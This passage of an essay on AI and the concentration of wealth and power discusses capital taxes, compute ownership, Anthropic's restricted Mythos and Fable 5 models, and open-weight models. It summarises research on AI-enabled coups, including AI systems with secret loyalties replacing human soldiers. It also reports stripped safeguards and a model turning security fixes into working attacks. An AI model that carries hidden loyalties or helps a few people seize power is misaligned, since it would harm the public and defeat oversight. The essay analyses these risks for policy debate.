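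Nearly all income would then come from capital, and Americans' wealth is much more unequal than their incomes. The richest 1 per cent own 54 per cent of the publicly traded shares that households hold, and the poorest half own 1 per cent. Housing makes up about 50 per cent of the poorest half's assets, and cheap houses can't be used to make robots.

This alone would make society very unequal, but inequality would not keep growing forever. Trammell and Patel argue that it would keep growing because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Suppose two people each have a million and earn 20 per cent a year. One reinvests nine-tenths of the income and the other reinvests half. After twenty years the first has about 27 million and the second less than 7 million. In the past, if all the rich had saved like the first person, returns would have fallen and wages risen, which would have limited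 the gap. With full automation, only taxes, bad luck and heirs who overspend would limit it. Trammell and Patel also expect poor countries to stop catching up, because investors would no longer go there for cheap labour.

### What other economists say

The economist Brian Albrecht finds it plausible that AI will raise capital's share of income, perhaps to 70 per cent. But in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he points out that the share can approach 100 per cent only if labour becomes worthless or capital grows without limit. Capital can grow without limit only if each new machine earns more than savers demand, however many machines already exist. Rognlie (2014), in *A note on Piketty and diminishing returns to capital*, had similarly objected to Piketty that more capital would push down the return on it.

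Albrecht adds that AI equipment goes out of date quickly. If it loses 30 per cent of its value each year and savers want a 3 per cent return, a new machine has to earn 33 per cent. This argument is weaker than it looks, because old chips lose value mainly when new ones do more for the same money, so the same saving also buys more computing every year. Inequality could also be extreme even if capital received well under 100 per cent of income. If capital received 80 per cent and people owned it as unequally as Americans own shares, the richest 1 per cent would receive at least 43 per cent of national income.

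Trammell and Patel want a global tax on capital, with higher rates on larger fortunes. Albrecht thinks workers would end up paying it. Suppose savers insist on a 5 per cent return after tax, and the government takes a fifth of the return. Savers invest less until the remaining machines earn 6.25 per cent before tax, which leaves them with 5 per cent. Workers then have fewer machines, and their wages fall. This objection is serious as long as machines make workers more productive. It matters much less in a fully automated economy, where few people would depend on wages, although the tax would still slow growth.

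Owners could also move their capital abroad. If an investor has equal amounts in two countries and puts all new investment in the one with lower taxes, then at a return of 5 per cent that country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after eight or nine years. At a return of 100 per cent, this takes less than a year.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026) would rely more on taxing consumption, and would tax capital only on returns above what was needed to attract the investment. If a company would have built a model for a profit of 10 billion and makes 40 billion, the government can tax the other 30 billion without discouraging the investment. In practice, it would have to guess the minimum profit the company would have accepted. Trammell and Patel agree that a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, would not discourage saving, but they expect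 ownership to become completely concentrated anyway. Such a tax may therefore address concerns about unequal living standards but not about unequal power.

Milanović would tax the highest capital incomes more and spread ownership more widely, though he admits that earlier attempts to spread it achieved little. Margaret Thatcher's "people's capitalism" ended up being mostly the sale of council houses. Even counting private pensions, 79 per cent of British households have almost no income from capital, compared with 84 per cent without them.

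There is little sign so far of whether AI is raising or lowering capital's share of income. By one measure, that share has reached 44 per cent in American business outside farming, above the historical range of 20 to 40 per cent in rich countries, but most of the rise came before ChatGPT was released.

### Who has the chips, the models and the money

Ownership of computing power is already concentrated. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Its data don't cover every chip.

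The companies that make the best-known models are mostly different from the ones that own the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading laboratories use, in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. Some of these estimates could be wrong by half a million or more.

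Together, the five used 6.1 million of the roughly 16 million running worldwide, or a little under 40 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Much of the computing power that Google and Meta own goes to other work, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see. However, OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2025, while the world total tripled. If two companies started with a fifth of the total between them and kept growing at those rates, they would have about four-fifths after five years. Epoch AI offers this as a naive illustration, and such growth may not be affordable, since the industry already spends close to $1 trillion a year on chips and data centres.

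AI revenue is more concentrated than model ability. In May 2026 the best released models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta scored between 155 and 159 on Epoch AI's general index, and the best Chinese model scored 152. But Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. It is harder to say who receives the wealth, because private companies don't have to publish full lists of shareholders. Small investors can seldom buy into them directly, and private companies' share of American corporate capital has grown from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent.

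### Who could use Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it did not plan to offer to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Criminals could have used the same ability to break into hospitals and power grids. Anthropic therefore gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the bank JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had anything similar.

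The safety reason was good, but the choice of partners also favoured some firms over their competitors. Later that month, Cyprus Mail (2026) carried a Reuters report that several American banks had the model while the rest of the industry tried to catch up. Payment Expert (2026) understood that the first group included no institution based in Europe. A German bank still benefited when Apple or Microsoft fixed software it used, but it couldn't use the model to search its own code, as JPMorgan could. At the start of June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

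On 9 June, nine weeks after the first announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that questions to Fable 5 about cybersecurity and biology were redirected to a weaker model. Selected partners received Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. The public therefore gained most of the model's abilities, but not the cybersecurity skills that had led Anthropic to restrict the earlier model.

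Three days later the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic complied by switching both models off for everybody. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed that somebody had found a narrow way around the safeguards, and argued that other public models could do the same things. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments.

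Two weeks later, big British banks still had no date for getting Mythos. Seers, in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*, quotes a government adviser who said the few banks in Britain with access were mainly the local operations of American lenders. In October Anthropic opened a scheme through which qualifying security professionals can apply for access to its most capable models.

A private company thus decided for two months who could use what may have been the world's best tool for finding software flaws. The government then overruled it in an evening, which supports Borretti's view that owners hold their position only while the state allows it. But nobody kept the general abilities to themselves for long. The restriction on hacking lasted much longer, and foreign firms had the least say in it.

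### Models that anyone can download

A government can't recall an open-weight model, because its developer has published the numbers that determine how it works, and anyone with enough hardware can run a copy. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had been on average four months behind the best closed ones. The gap had been about three months in October 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap for hacking at six to seven months. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* predicted that many rivals would have models like Mythos within six to twelve months.

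If these gaps hold, a company that alone has a new ability can expect rivals to match it within a year. That is good evidence against a lasting monopoly on any particular ability, but a lead of the same number of months can come to matter more. If the leading laboratories double their pace, a rival four months behind will be as far behind in ability as one eight months behind is now. Someone who downloads a model also doesn't get the chips to run a million copies of it. And the companies that give their models away, many of them Chinese, could stop.

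Users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, which creates the danger that Anthropic was trying to avoid. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that is best at hacking, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost about $1,000. Wider access weakens an elite but makes misuse easier, as in Bill Joy's essay.

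### Would the elite be experts?

AI companies still depend on their researchers, but less than they did. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this in *TasteVal* (October 2026) with eight open-ended problems in AI research. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate coding agent carried them out. The model needed less than half as much computing power as the best attempt at each problem by any of 24 recruited experts. People set the problems, so the study didn't test whether AI can decide what is worth studying.

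OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. This shows how much the researchers use AI, but not how much of the research it does, because agents can waste effort.

If the trend continues, AI companies' researchers will lose the leverage that OpenAI's staff had in 2023. Power would then lie with whoever can give the AI instructions and pay for its chips, probably executives, large shareholders and government officials. Experts who can tell whose instructions a model really follows might remain important, because if there are only a few dozen of them, everyone else has to trust them.

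In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that control of AI could help a few leaders seize power. People who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and those people can refuse. The coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 failed partly because members of an elite KGB unit would not storm the Russian parliament. The paper argues that AI systems that obey a few leaders could replace such people. Someone might also build a secret loyalty into systems that a government or an army later adopts, or restrict the most powerful AI abilities to a small group. The paper shows how a coup could happen, but gives no reliable way to estimate how likely one is. It also assumes that the plotters can make the AI obey them, which developers still can't guarantee.

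### What could restrain them

In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 per cent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8 per cent said too slowly. But the question was about speed, and someone who worries about jobs or accidents may not mind who owns the companies. People can also hold an opinion for years without voting on it.

The order against Fable 5 showed that a government can stop a leading AI company at once. But officials gave no public explanation, which may worry people who fear concentrated power. A law that let the government block a model only for stated reasons, with a quick appeal to a court, would restrain both the government and AI companies. But courts may be too slow if a model really is dangerous.

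Outside evaluators can tell the public what a company would prefer to keep quiet, but they can't stop the company from doing anything. In October Anthropic gave six people from METR access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can remove some information. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said that publishing it could help other developers go faster. That may be right, but the public then has to take METR's word for the conclusion.

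Giving everyone shares would spread income if people kept them. In the early 1990s Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and many sold them cheaply, often because they needed the money. A ban on selling would prevent this, but it would also stop a family from using its wealth in an emergency. Trammell and Patel suggest limiting how fast people may spend their capital, which has the same drawback.

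OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested in 2024 that people might receive a share of computing power instead of cash. Dividing the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 equally would have given each person on Earth less than three minutes of one chip's time a day. That share will grow as companies build more chips. But the chips would still sit in the data centres of a few companies, which could cut people off. Most people would probably also sell their minutes to large users.

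Trammell and Patel suggest that ordinary people could keep some leverage that doesn't depend on their work, because AI may let many of them cause great damage, for instance with engineered viruses. They hope that much milder leverage would be enough. A reader who had worked on *Gradual Disempowerment* replied that viruses harm people more than they harm a state run by machines, and that such a state would have a reason to control a population capable of attacking it. The reply is convincing, and a democracy that relied on its citizens' ability to start epidemics would also be a terrible place to live.

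### What to measure

The most important economic number is s, but economists can't read it directly off national statistics. If K/L doubled while capital's share rose from 40 to 45 per cent, the formula would give an s of about 1.4. But new technology can change the constant in the formula, which would make that estimate wrong. A better method would be to compare similar firms whose computing costs fell by different amounts, perhaps because only some had a cheap long-term contract. If wages became a smaller part of costs where computing became cheaper, s would be above 1 in those firms. The same result across most industries would support Trammell and Patel's forecast. If wages became a larger part of costs, workers would still be the bottleneck.

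Their claim that inequality would grow without limit also depends on richer people continuing to earn higher returns. In 2020, Andreas Fagereng and colleagues used Norwegian tax records, which cover everyone's wealth, to show that returns rose with wealth. Repeating the study every few years would show whether good AI advice narrows the gap or private AI companies widen it.

A good first measure of control is the share of computing power that the top two laboratories use. At the rates in Epoch AI's illustration, it would rise from about a fifth at the end of 2025 to nearly half at the end of 2028. Researchers could also record how long each new ability is limited to selected users, who asks for it and is refused, and how much it costs to run the first open-weight model that matches it. If exclusive access lasted longer each year and covered more than hacking and biology, the critics' case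 would be much stronger. If open-weight models caught up within months at a price that small firms could pay, it would be hard to argue that a few companies had the technology to themselves.

A laboratory could test whether it still needs human researchers by leaving a random half of its projects entirely to AI, then asking outside scientists to judge all the results without knowing which projects AI had done alone. If the AI-only projects did just as well, the researchers could no longer restrain their employers by threatening to leave.
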